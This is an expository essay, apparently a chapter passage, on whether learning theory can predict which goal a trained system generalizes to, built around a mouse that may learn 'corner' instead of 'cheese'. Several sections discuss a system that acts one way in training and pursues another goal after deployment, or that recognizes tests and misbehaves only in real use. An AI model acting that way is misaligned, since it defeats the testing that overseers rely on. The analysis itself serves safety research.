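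Suppose the designers save computation by giving the mouse a network that cannot detect cheese, which reduces the class from 2^1000 policies to 2^100. If the cheese is in the corner in every training maze, a policy that always runs to the corner has a perfect record. The finite-class bound now requires about 7,400 episodes, roughly a tenth as many as before. This is an improvement by the theory's standards, but no policy in the class pursues the intended goal.

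The argument also gives no reason to expect simple hypotheses within a class. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who remarked of similar results in 1978 that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". An equally small class of complicated hypotheses would get the same guarantee. VC dimension is a property of a whole class, so it cannot rank the cheese-seeking and corner-running policies if both are in the same class. Anyone who predicts that the mouse will learn to run to the corner because that policy is simpler needs a different argument.

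### Green before grue

One way to rank the hypotheses is to sort them into sets and compare the sets' VC dimensions. Steel (2009), in *Testability and Ockham's Razor*, applies this idea to Goodman's riddle. VC dimension is attractive here because it depends only on the labels that hypotheses give, not on the words that describe them, so speakers of "green" and speakers of "grue" will agree about it.

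Suppose "all emeralds are green" forms one set of hypotheses, and the grue hypotheses, one for each possible switching time *t*, form another. The first set has VC dimension 0, since a single hypothesis can label an emerald in only one way. The second has VC dimension 1, because *t* can be chosen to make any one emerald green or blue, but no choice makes an earlier emerald blue and a later one green. A learner that starts with the set of lower VC dimension will therefore predict green until it sees a blue emerald.

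Steel connects this with *formal learning theory*, a separate tradition that studies whether a method eventually settles on the truth and how many times it changes its mind on the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains why green does better by that standard. Someone who predicts green changes her mind at most once, when a blue emerald turns up. Someone who sees one green emerald and guesses that the switch will come at the third has to drop that guess if the emeralds stay green, and eventually settle on "all green". A blue emerald could then force a second change. *Mind changes and testability*, an earlier version of Steel's paper, gives the general result that, for a class of problems that includes Goodman's, a reliable method minimizes the maximum number of mind changes if and only if it always conjectures from the set with the lowest VC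 dimension that is consistent with the data.

This is a reason to prefer green, but it depends on which hypotheses are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions versions of the riddle in which the same kind of analysis favours grue. The analysis also doesn't clearly favour either the cheese or the corner. Each policy taken alone has VC dimension 0. One could place "go to the corner" in a family of policies for going to fixed places, and "go to the cheese" in a family for going to kinds of object, but then the ranking would depend on the choice of families.

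The hardest case is a mouse that goes to the cheese throughout training and to the corner afterwards. A forecaster who follows Steel's rule predicts that the mouse will keep going to the cheese. If the only possibilities are a permanent cheese-seeker and a mouse that switches at some time *t*, she will change her mind at most once. But she will do so only when she first sees the mouse run to the corner, after it has been put into use. The rule minimizes the number of corrections but doesn't limit how late they come or how much damage the mouse does first.

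Steel's result is even less help in predicting whether training will produce such a mouse. No training maze can distinguish the switching policy from the permanent cheese-seeker. The result would favour the cheese-seeker only if the training algorithm chose policies as a learner minimizing mind changes would, and nobody has shown that the algorithms that train neural networks do this.

### Networks that can learn random labels

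In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues reported an experiment that changed how researchers saw these guarantees. They took a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten categories and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". Standard image-recognition networks still learned to reproduce the labels perfectly. These networks did no better than chance on new images, because the random labels had no relation to the images, but networks of the same design did well on new images when trained with the correct labels.

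The experiment did not contradict any theorem. But if a class can fit random labels on the whole training set, its uniform-convergence bound allows almost any gap between training and test error. The bound therefore could not explain why the networks trained on correct labels generalized. The explanation had to involve more than the set of functions the network could represent.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the classical theory will survive. Sterkenburg grants that it seems unable to explain how deep networks generalize, and he cites Mikhail Belkin's 2021 call for a new framework. But he thinks the classical theory's core components could still have an essential role in newer theory, and his 2026 paper still calls it arguably the main mathematical framework for machine learning. Much of the newer work uses bounds that depend on the learning algorithm or the hypothesis learned,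 such as PAC-Bayes bounds, which include a prior over hypotheses. Many researchers have also turned to the training process and its inductive biases.

### Perfect test loss and unfamiliar prompts

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that explaining why networks do well on test data would not be enough to understand language models. They consider models with the lowest possible test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text from the same source as its training data. Several different models can share that minimum. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found, and Reizinger and colleagues add that even infinite data would not remove it. If a prompt has zero probability under the training distribution, the model's response to it doesn't affect the loss.

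They demonstrated this with a small language model trained on strings of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules. The numbers of *a*s and *b*s match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. They then gave the model prompts such as "abaa", which already break the second rule, and checked whether its completions made the numbers match. They did so 43.7% of the time on average over 20 random seeds, compared with zero before training.

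The researchers also trained two other models with an extra loss term that encouraged this behaviour on the unfamiliar prompts in one model and discouraged it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they made the numbers match. This shows how much behaviour can vary at the same test loss, but not how much it would vary between ordinary training runs, because the extra term targeted the unfamiliar prompts. The 43.7% is the better guide to ordinary training, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to the model's inductive biases.

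Real training data rarely rule out any prompt completely, so Reizinger and colleagues also consider prompts that are possible but extremely rare. Their example is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They prove that, for an idealized training distribution, a model can match the distribution as closely as one likes and still fail to learn from long prompts of this kind. They construct such a model by changing predictions on only a few sequences, which are so rare that the change hardly affects the loss.

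The last example is two networks that compute exactly the same function with different weights. No test of their behaviour could tell them apart, even off-distribution, but they may diverge after the same further training. Two mice that behave identically in every possible maze might therefore respond differently if the designers later tried to correct them with new mazes.

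## Guarantees when deployment differs from training

A PAC guarantee covers new mazes from the generator that supplied the training mazes. Designers who want a guarantee for the mouse elsewhere must also assume something about how the new mazes differ from the old ones. The simplest assumption limits how much more often any maze can appear in deployment than in training.

### The cost of rare mazes

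Let P be the distribution of mazes in training and Q the distribution in deployment. Suppose that no maze is more than w times as probable under Q as under P. A policy's deployment error is the total probability under Q of the mazes where it fails. Each of these mazes contributes at most w times as much as it did under P, so

deployment error ≤ w × training error

Here "training error" means the risk on P, not the failure rate in a sample.

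Suppose 0.1% of training mazes are distinguishing, and deployment consists only of those mazes, in the same relative proportions. Each is then 1,000 times as probable in deployment as in training, so w is 1,000. To guarantee a deployment error of at most 5%, the designers need a training error of at most 0.005%. With the earlier example's 2^1000 policies and 99% confidence, the finite-class bound then requires about 14 million training mazes, compared with 69,800 for a training error of 1%.

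The bound can be exact. A mouse that runs to the corner and fails in every distinguishing maze has a training error of 0.1% and a deployment error of 100%, which equals the bound of 1,000 times the training error.

If a maze can occur in deployment but never in training, no finite w is large enough. When the cheese is always in the corner in training and never there in deployment, the two distributions don't overlap, so the bound guarantees nothing, and zero error in training is compatible with any error in deployment.

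### The domain-adaptation bound

The ratio w is also hard to measure, because it compares probabilities maze by maze and most possible mazes will never turn up in a sample. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a coarser comparison that only registers differences the hypothesis class can detect. Their bound is for questions with two possible answers. For the mouse, imagine that every maze has one fork and that the correct turn, left or right, is the one that leads to the cheese. The learner has training mazes labelled with the correct turn, and deployment mazes without labels. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every hypothesis h in the class satisfies

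deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + ½d + λ

Two hypotheses in the class may disagree at different rates in training and deployment. The *divergence* d is twice the largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs in the class. Estimating d doesn't require labels, and the number of mazes needed depends on the VC dimension of the class.

The *joint error* λ is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single hypothesis in the class achieves.

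To prove the bound, let h\* be the hypothesis with that lowest total. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where h and h\* disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in deployment than in training, and in training they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So the deployment error of h is at most its training error, plus ½d, plus the training and deployment errors of h\*, which sum to λ.

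Suppose the cheese and the corner lie on different branches in 0.1% of training mazes and in all deployment mazes. If the network can detect cheese, the class contains both the cheese rule and the corner rule. Their rate of disagreement rises from 0.1% in training to 100% in deployment, so ½d is at least 0.999 and the bound allows almost complete failure. If the network cannot detect cheese, and the walls follow the same distribution in both settings, ½d is zero. But λ is then about 1, because any rule that usually turns the right way in training will usually turn the wrong way in deployment.

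For designers who want the mouse to reach the cheese, a small λ means only that some policy in the class does well in both training and deployment. A forecaster who wants to predict what the trained mouse will do has to apply the bound differently, using the turns the mouse actually takes as labels and descriptions of its goal as hypotheses. A small λ then means that one description fits the mouse's behaviour in both training and deployment, which is a large part of what the forecaster wants to know. If the mouse seeks cheese in training and the corner afterwards, λ is small only if the class includes goals that switch.

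The forecaster can't check this from training data either. Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ cannot generally be estimated without labels from the test distribution. To get those labels, the forecaster would have to watch the mouse in deployment.

### Two futures with the same training data

Much work on the subject assumes *covariate shift*, which means that the inputs may change but the correct answer for each input does not. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that covariate shift combined with only a small d or only a small λ is not enough for a guarantee, even for a cleverer learner.

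One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. Training contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and deployment contains only the even-numbered ones. The hypotheses are cut-offs, which label every point below some value 1 and every other point 0. Because the odd and even points alternate finely, no pair of cut-offs disagrees much more often on one set than on the other, so d is tiny. The labelling rule doesn't change either, since no point appears in both sets. But the even points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and the learner's data would be the same in both cases. Whatever the learner predicts, and however much more data of the same kind it gets, its error rates in the two cases add to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

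For the mouse, the two cases would be a future that rewards reaching the cheese and one that rewards reaching the corner, after identical training. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular mouse will do badly in the one future its designers care about. An inductive bias towards cheese would produce the right behaviour in that future.

The same paper considers the popular remedy of giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble deployment. It describes two tasks with almost the same d and λ. Reweighting lowers the deployment error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

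Stavropoulos's paper, from November 2026, improves the classical bound by removing the training-error term, leaving only the divergence, λ and a small margin. The method looks for a predictor whose disagreement with each hypothesis in the class, on deployment inputs, is no greater than that hypothesis's training error. This requirement is sensible, since a hypothesis with almost no training error is plausible. But in the fork mazes, the cheese rule and the corner rule both have almost no training error and always disagree in deployment, so no predictor can agree closely with both. The predictor that comes closest to meeting the requirement turns left or right more or less at random.

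### Learners that stop when goals disagree

In situations like this, the learner could also decline to answer. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) gave the first general guarantees for such learners when the training and deployment distributions are arbitrary. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment examples. It must rarely decline on inputs from the training distribution and rarely give a wrong answer on inputs from deployment. They call this *PQ learning*, after the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q.

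Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a hypothesis h to the training data.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs.
3. Decline to answer wherever h and the rival disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until no such rival is left.

If the cheese was in the corner in every training maze, h might be "go to the corner". "Go to the cheese" is then a rival, and the learner declines at forks where the two goals require different turns. It would decline at the same forks if h were "go to the cheese", because the corner rule would then be the rival. The designers don't have to think of the rival, because the search covers the whole class.

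The guarantee holds for any class of finite VC dimension that contains the correct rule, provided the rule stays the same in deployment. The error falls as one over the square root of the sample size, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this rate is essentially the best possible. Their limit on how often the learner declines to answer in deployment grows with the distance between the training and deployment distributions. If these have no overlap, the learner may decline every time.

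In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) require the learner either to reject the whole deployment sample or to output a classifier with low error on the deployment distribution. The learner must almost always accept if the inputs come from the same distribution as in training, so it cannot reject everything. One of their methods compares the averages of the inputs, their squares, their products and so on between training and deployment, and rejects the sample if these differ too much. When no hypothesis fits both settings perfectly, the guaranteed error grows in proportion to λ, and they prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

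These learners can be fast when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve, and the hypotheses are simple. Speed is harder to achieve without an assumption about the training distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting whole samples is then computationally as hard as rejecting individual inputs. Even for *halfspaces*, which separate "yes" from "no" with a flat boundary, a fast method would also solve a problem that has been open in learning theory for decades. Any class that contains the halfspaces is at least as hard, including the functions neural networks can represent. The difficulty for halfspaces disappears if the learner can ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses. This gives designers another reason to pick informative mazes instead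 of collecting more random ones.

A mouse makes a sequence of choices, and an early mistake affects what it meets later. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this setting. Its learner imitates an expert, whose states and actions it sees in training but whose states alone it sees in the new environment. It keeps all the policies that match the training demonstrations, follows one of them, and checks its actions against a small set of the others, called validators. It stops as soon as a validator would act differently. A mouse that learned this way would follow the path that leads towards both the cheese and the corner, and stop where the two routes separate.

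Goel and colleagues prove that such a learner rarely stops in the training environment and, in the new one, does almost as well as the expert until it stops. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of policies. But for 2^1000 deterministic policies and 99% confidence, their explicit bound requires about 135 million demonstrations from each environment to keep both the stopping rate and the shortfall (as a share of the maximum cost) below 10%.

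None of these methods predicts which goal an ordinary mouse will learn, because it has no rule for stopping and will pick one of the two routes. They do help a forecaster find the situations where a prediction is needed.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

The mouse's designers can also change the training objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two objectives, maximizing average reward over a fixed distribution of mazes and minimizing worst-case regret, and prove a theorem about each.

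Total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1. A maze is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible reward for the intended goal. Other mazes are non-distinguishing. The share of mazes that are C-distinguishing is α in training and β in deployment, where β > α.

Their first theorem assumes training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best intended reward there.

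The proof constructs the policy so that it pursues the proxy in every maze. In each C-distinguishing maze, the policy is proxy-optimal but does badly on the intended goal. In every other maze, it loses nothing on the intended goal. It can lose at most 1 in a share α of the training mazes, so its average loss in training is at most α, and therefore at most ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the mazes. With α and ε both 0.001, β equal to 1 and C equal to 0.9, it loses at most 0.001 on average in training and more than 0.9 in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this shows only that misgeneralization is possible, because they do not model inductive bias. The proof does not establish how often training finds such a policy.

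In the second theorem, an adversary responds to each policy by choosing the distribution of mazes on which its regret is highest. The designers look for a policy that makes this worst-case regret as small as possible:

minimize over policies: (maximum over maze distributions: expected regret)

If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best achievable on every distribution over the same set of mazes. This includes the deployment distribution, whatever α and β are.

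The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole maze. One policy can then act optimally in every maze, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every distribution of mazes, because the adversary chooses the worst one. A mouse that always runs to the corner does not meet this bound, since the adversary can choose a distribution in which the cheese is always elsewhere, raising the mouse's regret to nearly 1. The adversary needs no information about the proxy goal.

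There is no factor of w here, and inductive bias no longer matters much, since every policy that meets the condition does well on the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every distribution must have a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. The guarantee weakens if the policy can't see everything relevant about the maze, because even the best policy may then have some unavoidable regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary keeps choosing mazes where no improvement is possible, and learning elsewhere can stall.

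### What happened in the mazes

Real training only approximates this ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations in three small grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the corner in one world and usually on a dish in another. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and the proxy goal was to collect keys for their own sake. Keys were scarce in ordinary training levels and plentiful in distinguishing levels.

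The simpler method stores up to 4,096 levels on which the agent seems to have high regret, and trains the agent on them again. The other method also makes small edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. Both must estimate regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy would do. The researchers tried a realistic estimate of this, based on the highest reward the agent had ever earned in the level, and an exact value calculated with a path-finding algorithm.

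In the corner mazes, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing before it generalized correctly. All the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The editing method with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute in the dish world, where 1.5 billion steps prevented less misgeneralization at the lowest shares than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

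In the world of keys and chests, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used the realistic estimate. The agent rarely earned a high reward in the distinguishing levels, where chests were scarce, so its best past score was a poor estimate of what was achievable. Researchers are still working on this problem, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

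Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that looked for levels with low reward instead of high regret. For most training distributions, about 80% of the levels it stored were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has no regret, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that measures regret accurately would not favor it.

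Another experiment shows the influence of inductive bias. In the main version of the dish world, the network's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When the input marked each once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. The mazes and rewards were the same, so this change in the input must have affected which goal the network learned, and neither theorem has a term for that effect.

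### Situations that designers cannot generate or score

The second theorem covers deployment only if the adversary could have chosen the same situations in training. The regret-based methods also misgeneralized when no training maze was distinguishing and the edits could not move the cheese. Even with no distinguishing mazes in the original distribution, they succeeded when the researchers allowed edits that put the cheese in a random place. Designers who had not thought of moving the cheese might not have included such an edit. The adversary can search a large space of mazes, but the designers have to define that space. No maze in it can rule out a goal that switches to the corner once training ends.

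The reward must also be correct in the situations the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases. If the reward favours the wrong goal in those cases, finding them faster is harmful. In the earlier example of a system that judges computer code, a human engineer labels some subtle bugs as correct code. An adversary that measures regret with those labels would seek out code on which an honest system disagrees with the engineer, and training on that code would teach the system to repeat the engineer's mistakes.

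A model that can tell tests from real use breaks the sampling assumption in a similar way. Suppose the mouse runs to the corner only when the walls are grey. If all the test mazes have white walls and all the real ones have grey walls, the two sets don't overlap, w is infinite, and even a million successful tests put no limit on the error in deployment. If 0.1% of test mazes and 99% of real ones have grey walls, w is at least 990, and the mouse will reveal its other goal in at most about one test in 1,000.

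A difference between tests and real use can break the guarantee even if the testers overlook it, because only the model has to detect it. Researchers can estimate how far two data sources diverge by training a classifier to tell them apart, and a model that recognizes tests is already such a classifier. To restore the guarantee, the designers would have to draw their tests from real use or make tests so similar to it that the model cannot tell them apart.

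## Bayesian prediction with a simplicity prior

Bayes' rule gives an answer even in mazes where PAC guarantees put no useful limit on errors. Every hypothesis that still has weight after training makes a prediction about the new maze, and a Bayesian averages these predictions in proportion to the hypotheses' weights.

### A three-bit head start

Suppose a Bayesian learner has to predict where the reward will be in each maze, and it has two hypotheses, "at the corner" and "at the cheese". In some fixed language, the shortest description of the corner hypothesis takes 100 bits and the shortest description of the cheese hypothesis takes 103. (These numbers are made up.) A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of n bits a weight proportional to 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior odds are

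corner : cheese = 2^(−100) : 2^(−103) = 8 : 1

If the cheese is in the corner, both hypotheses give the same probability to whatever happens, so the odds stay at 8 to 1, even after a million such mazes. When the learner first meets a maze with the cheese elsewhere, it gives the corner a probability of 8/9, or about 89%.

Now suppose the learner finds out that the reward in that maze was at the cheese, and that 1% of such records are wrong. This record had a probability of 0.99 under the cheese hypothesis and 0.01 under the corner hypothesis, so

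posterior odds = 8 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.08

and the probability of the corner hypothesis falls to about 7.5%. A second maze of the same kind would reduce it to less than 0.1%.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that shows when enough data will outweigh a prior. If the observations are independent, each one raises the logarithm of the odds of the true theory against a rival by an average amount equal to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between them, which measures how differently the two theories distribute probability over the possible observations. In the example, a maze that distinguishes the theories adds about 6.5 bits on average, easily enough to overcome a three-bit prior advantage. A maze with the cheese in the corner adds exactly zero, so even a million such mazes would leave the odds unchanged.

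Real training can respond much less to rare evidence than the learner in the example does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner-running agents had encountered many levels that distinguished the goals, while the example's learner would have favored the other goal after the first such level. A Bayesian description of that training would need a much higher prior probability for the corner goal or much weaker updating.

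### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, makes "shortest description" precise. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because few such sequences can be described much more briefly than by listing every flip.

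In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to define a prior over all possible data. Imagine feeding random bits to the universal machine as its program. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so the probability that the output begins with a string x is

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over the shortest inputs p that make the output begin with x

The predictor chooses probabilities for the next bit by comparing M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1. It can also be written as a mixture of every process a program can describe, with a weight of about 2^(−K) on each. Nobody can run the predictor exactly, because no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything.

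Solomonoff proved that this predictor makes only a limited total error. The version in Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008) that best suits the mouse has questions and answers. Each maze is a question and the place of the reward is the answer, which the predictor learns after making its prediction. If the process that produces the answers has a description of k bits, then

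expected total squared error < k ln 2

The error here is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over every possible symbol at every step. Some statements of the theorem give ½K ln 2 instead of K ln 2 because they count only the error in the probability of a 1. For K = 103 bits, K ln 2 is about 71.

The proof is short if each answer is a single noiseless bit. The mixture gives the true hypothesis a weight of 2^(−103), so the probability it assigns to the true sequence never falls below 2^(−103). That probability at least halves each time the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most 103 times, however long the sequence is.

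Unlike a PAC bound, this one does not mention a training distribution. It holds for any series of mazes.

### When the errors come

The bound limits the total error but allows all of it to come after deployment. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, point out that the predictor is too general for us to say anything useful about its accuracy at a particular time. Solomonoff describes a system that answers algebra questions until its errors are small and is then suddenly asked about linguistics. It will probably do badly at first. This is consistent with the theorem, because a process that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so k is larger and the bound allows more error.

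Chernov and colleagues also bound the error that remains after the predictor has seen some data x. The remaining error is at most K(μ|x) ln 2, plus a constant and a term for the length of x. Here K(μ|x) is the number of bits needed to describe the true process μ to someone who already has x. In one of their examples, the data are the same random-looking picture repeated over and over. The picture takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original bound is very large, but once the predictor has seen one copy, the remaining error is at most a small constant.

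Training mazes with the cheese in the corner contain no information about whether the right goal is the cheese or the corner. In the two-hypothesis example, the cheese hypothesis still has a weight of 1/9 after training, so the learner needs only about 3.2 bits of information to identify it. A Bayesian learner that wrongly went to the corner once would correct itself almost immediately.

It can do so only if someone tells it where the reward was. Without feedback in deployment, the odds stay at 8 to 1 and the mouse can make the same mistake in every maze. Even with feedback, making few mistakes doesn't help much if the first one is a disaster.

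### A mixture hedges, but the mouse runs one way

The mixture keeps both hypotheses, and at a fork it gives 89% to one route and 11% to the other. The trained mouse is a single function from mazes to moves, and it may simply run to the corner. A forecaster therefore needs a further assumption to get from the mixture to the mouse. If each training run is like a random draw from the posterior, about 89 of every 100 random seeds will produce corner-runners. If training always finds the most probable hypothesis, all 100 will. (Whether networks have anything like a simplicity prior is a separate, empirical question.)

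A single network can also learn to behave like a mixture. Suppose researchers train it to predict sequences from many environments drawn at random from a prior. The predictor with the lowest possible expected loss is then the Bayesian mixture for that prior. A network that learns this predictor adapts to each new sequence as it reads, without any change to its weights.

Real training reaches that optimum only approximately. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the extra prediction error that results. Let η be the gap, in bits, between the network's expected loss and the best possible. Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the extra error is at most a constant times η. In a single environment with prior weight w, it can be as large as a constant times η/w. With a weight of 2^(−103) and a gap of 0.001 bits, this limit is around 10^28, which is too large to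 constrain the error in practice.

They prove that the bad case is possible by altering the ideal predictor so that, for a long stretch after one rare history, it assigns 50% probability to each symbol. This hardly raises the average loss, since the history almost never occurs, but the errors accumulate in the environment where it always occurs. If no environment becomes more than C times as probable in deployment as in training, Li and Teng's bound on the error grows with log C + Cη. C plays much the same role here as w did in the bound for rare mazes.

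### Which language?

Description lengths depend on the language they are written in. By the *invariance theorem*, switching from one universal machine to another changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. Solomonoff's predictor therefore does well with any universal machine, given enough data.

But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and a change of a few bits would be enough to reverse the prediction about the mouse. In a language with a short built-in word for cheese, "cheese" might take 99 bits and "corner" 104, which makes the prior odds 32 to 1 in favour of the cheese. The training mazes would not change these odds either, so the invariance theorem is less reassuring here than in cases where data can correct a bad prior.

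This is Goodman's riddle again. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares speakers of "grue" to programmers whose language has no multiplication, only a built-in function for 17x − y − x² + 2xy. They could define multiplication, but the definition would look complicated. *Law without law* (2017) applies a theorem about Solomonoff-style prediction to a grue-like property that flips after a large number N of observations. The theorem covers the ordinary property and the flipping one equally, because it guarantees only that a pattern will probably continue if it has already held for long enough. An observer who has made fewer than N observations has no guarantee about either.

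One reply is that some languages are more natural than others. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to define a machine-independent prior by favouring machines that other machines can easily simulate, but he found that the procedure doesn't settle on any distribution. Solomonoff came to accept that the choice of machine is subjective. He recommended building prior knowledge into the machine by giving short names to the concepts one expects to need.

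A better reply for someone forecasting what a particular network will learn is that they only need a language in which short descriptions match what this kind of network tends to learn, not the correct language for describing the universe. Experiments can measure what affects this tendency, such as the repeated marking of the dish in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' input. Before any experiments, though, "corner is simpler" is a claim about the forecaster's language.

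### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that the success of Solomonoff's predictor, which prefers short programs and provably converges to the truth, does not show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The argument relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter about the predictors produced by feeding random bits to different universal machines. These predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures that give positive weight to every *effective* process, provided the weights are effective too. A process is effective if a computer can approximate its probabilities from below.

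The supposed preference for simplicity is therefore the assumption that the data come from an effective process. The convergence theorem makes the same assumption, but it doesn't depend on simplicity, because a Bayesian's predictions will converge for any countable set of hypotheses with any positive weights, if the truth is in the set. On Sterkenburg's account, the argument shows only that a predictor that assumes an effective process will converge if the process is effective.

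Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses has to favour short ones in a weak sense. At most 1,000 hypotheses can each have a probability of 0.001 or more, so every description beyond some length must have a probability below 0.001. But this only forces probabilities down as descriptions get arbitrarily long, so a prior can still give a 103-bit hypothesis more probability than a 100-bit one.

Sterkenburg suggests a different defence. If every method of prediction that people could use must be effective, then Solomonoff's predictor will eventually do as well as any of them. This defence has its own difficulty, which he discusses in a later chapter. Sterkenburg (2026) describes a conflict, first noticed by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, between wanting a universal predictor that a computer can fully carry out and wanting one that can learn every computable pattern. No predictor can do both,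 because if a computer can calculate each of its predictions, a computer can also output the opposite bit each time, which generates a sequence on which the predictor always fails.

### Agents that never test their beliefs

A bad prior can do more lasting damage to an agent that acts than to one that only predicts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, an idealized agent that uses Solomonoff's prior over environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

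For any computable policy, such as "go to the corner", Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives reward again once the agent deviates. They then build a prior that puts nearly all its weight on this punishing environment and still gives some weight to every other one, as a universal prior must. While the agent goes to the corner, the punishing environment and the ordinary ones produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so the weight on the punishing environment never changes. If that weight is 99%, the agent will deviate only if it expects about 1% of the maximum reward or less from continuing.

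The arithmetic is the same as with the 8-to-1 odds, except that here the agent's own behaviour prevents it from seeing the evidence that would distinguish the hypotheses. In pure prediction, the next symbol arrives whatever the predictor expected, so changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such bound holds for AIXI.

One could object that this prior is contrived, and they agree that the machine behind it is unnatural. But the machine is hard to exclude with a simple rule. Requiring that it be able to imitate a normal machine with a short program does not work, because in the 99% case the imitation takes only about seven extra bits.

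A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were the real one. However, Leike and Hutter note that one agent guaranteed to do well eventually has to explore by taking actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lead to large losses. An ordinary mouse in training makes some random moves, so it isn't stuck in quite this way, but exploring can't help if the cheese is always in the corner of the training mazes.

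### Goals and irrationality

Simplicity also fails as a way to read an agent's goal from its behaviour, unless one already knows how rational the agent is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), behaviour has two parts, a reward function R and a *planner* p that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the complete policy wants to recover both. There is always more than one answer:

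- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this policy for every reward function.
- The agent gets reward for doing exactly what it does, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and its planner picks the worst action.

These silly pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour can be, because every such pair must contain enough information to produce the policy, and each silly pair needs only a few bits more than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, then so does the opposite reward with a planner that reverses the reward and then applies p. The two pairs have descriptions of almost the same length. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese could want cheese and pursue it competently, or it could hate cheese and always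 act against its own preferences.

More mazes will not distinguish these two, because they behave identically in every maze. The results depend on the language being "reasonable", since one could always invent a language in which the right answer has the shortest code. The claim that the sensible answer is more complicated than the silly ones is a conjecture, supported by a list of the details about human biases that a sensible account would need.

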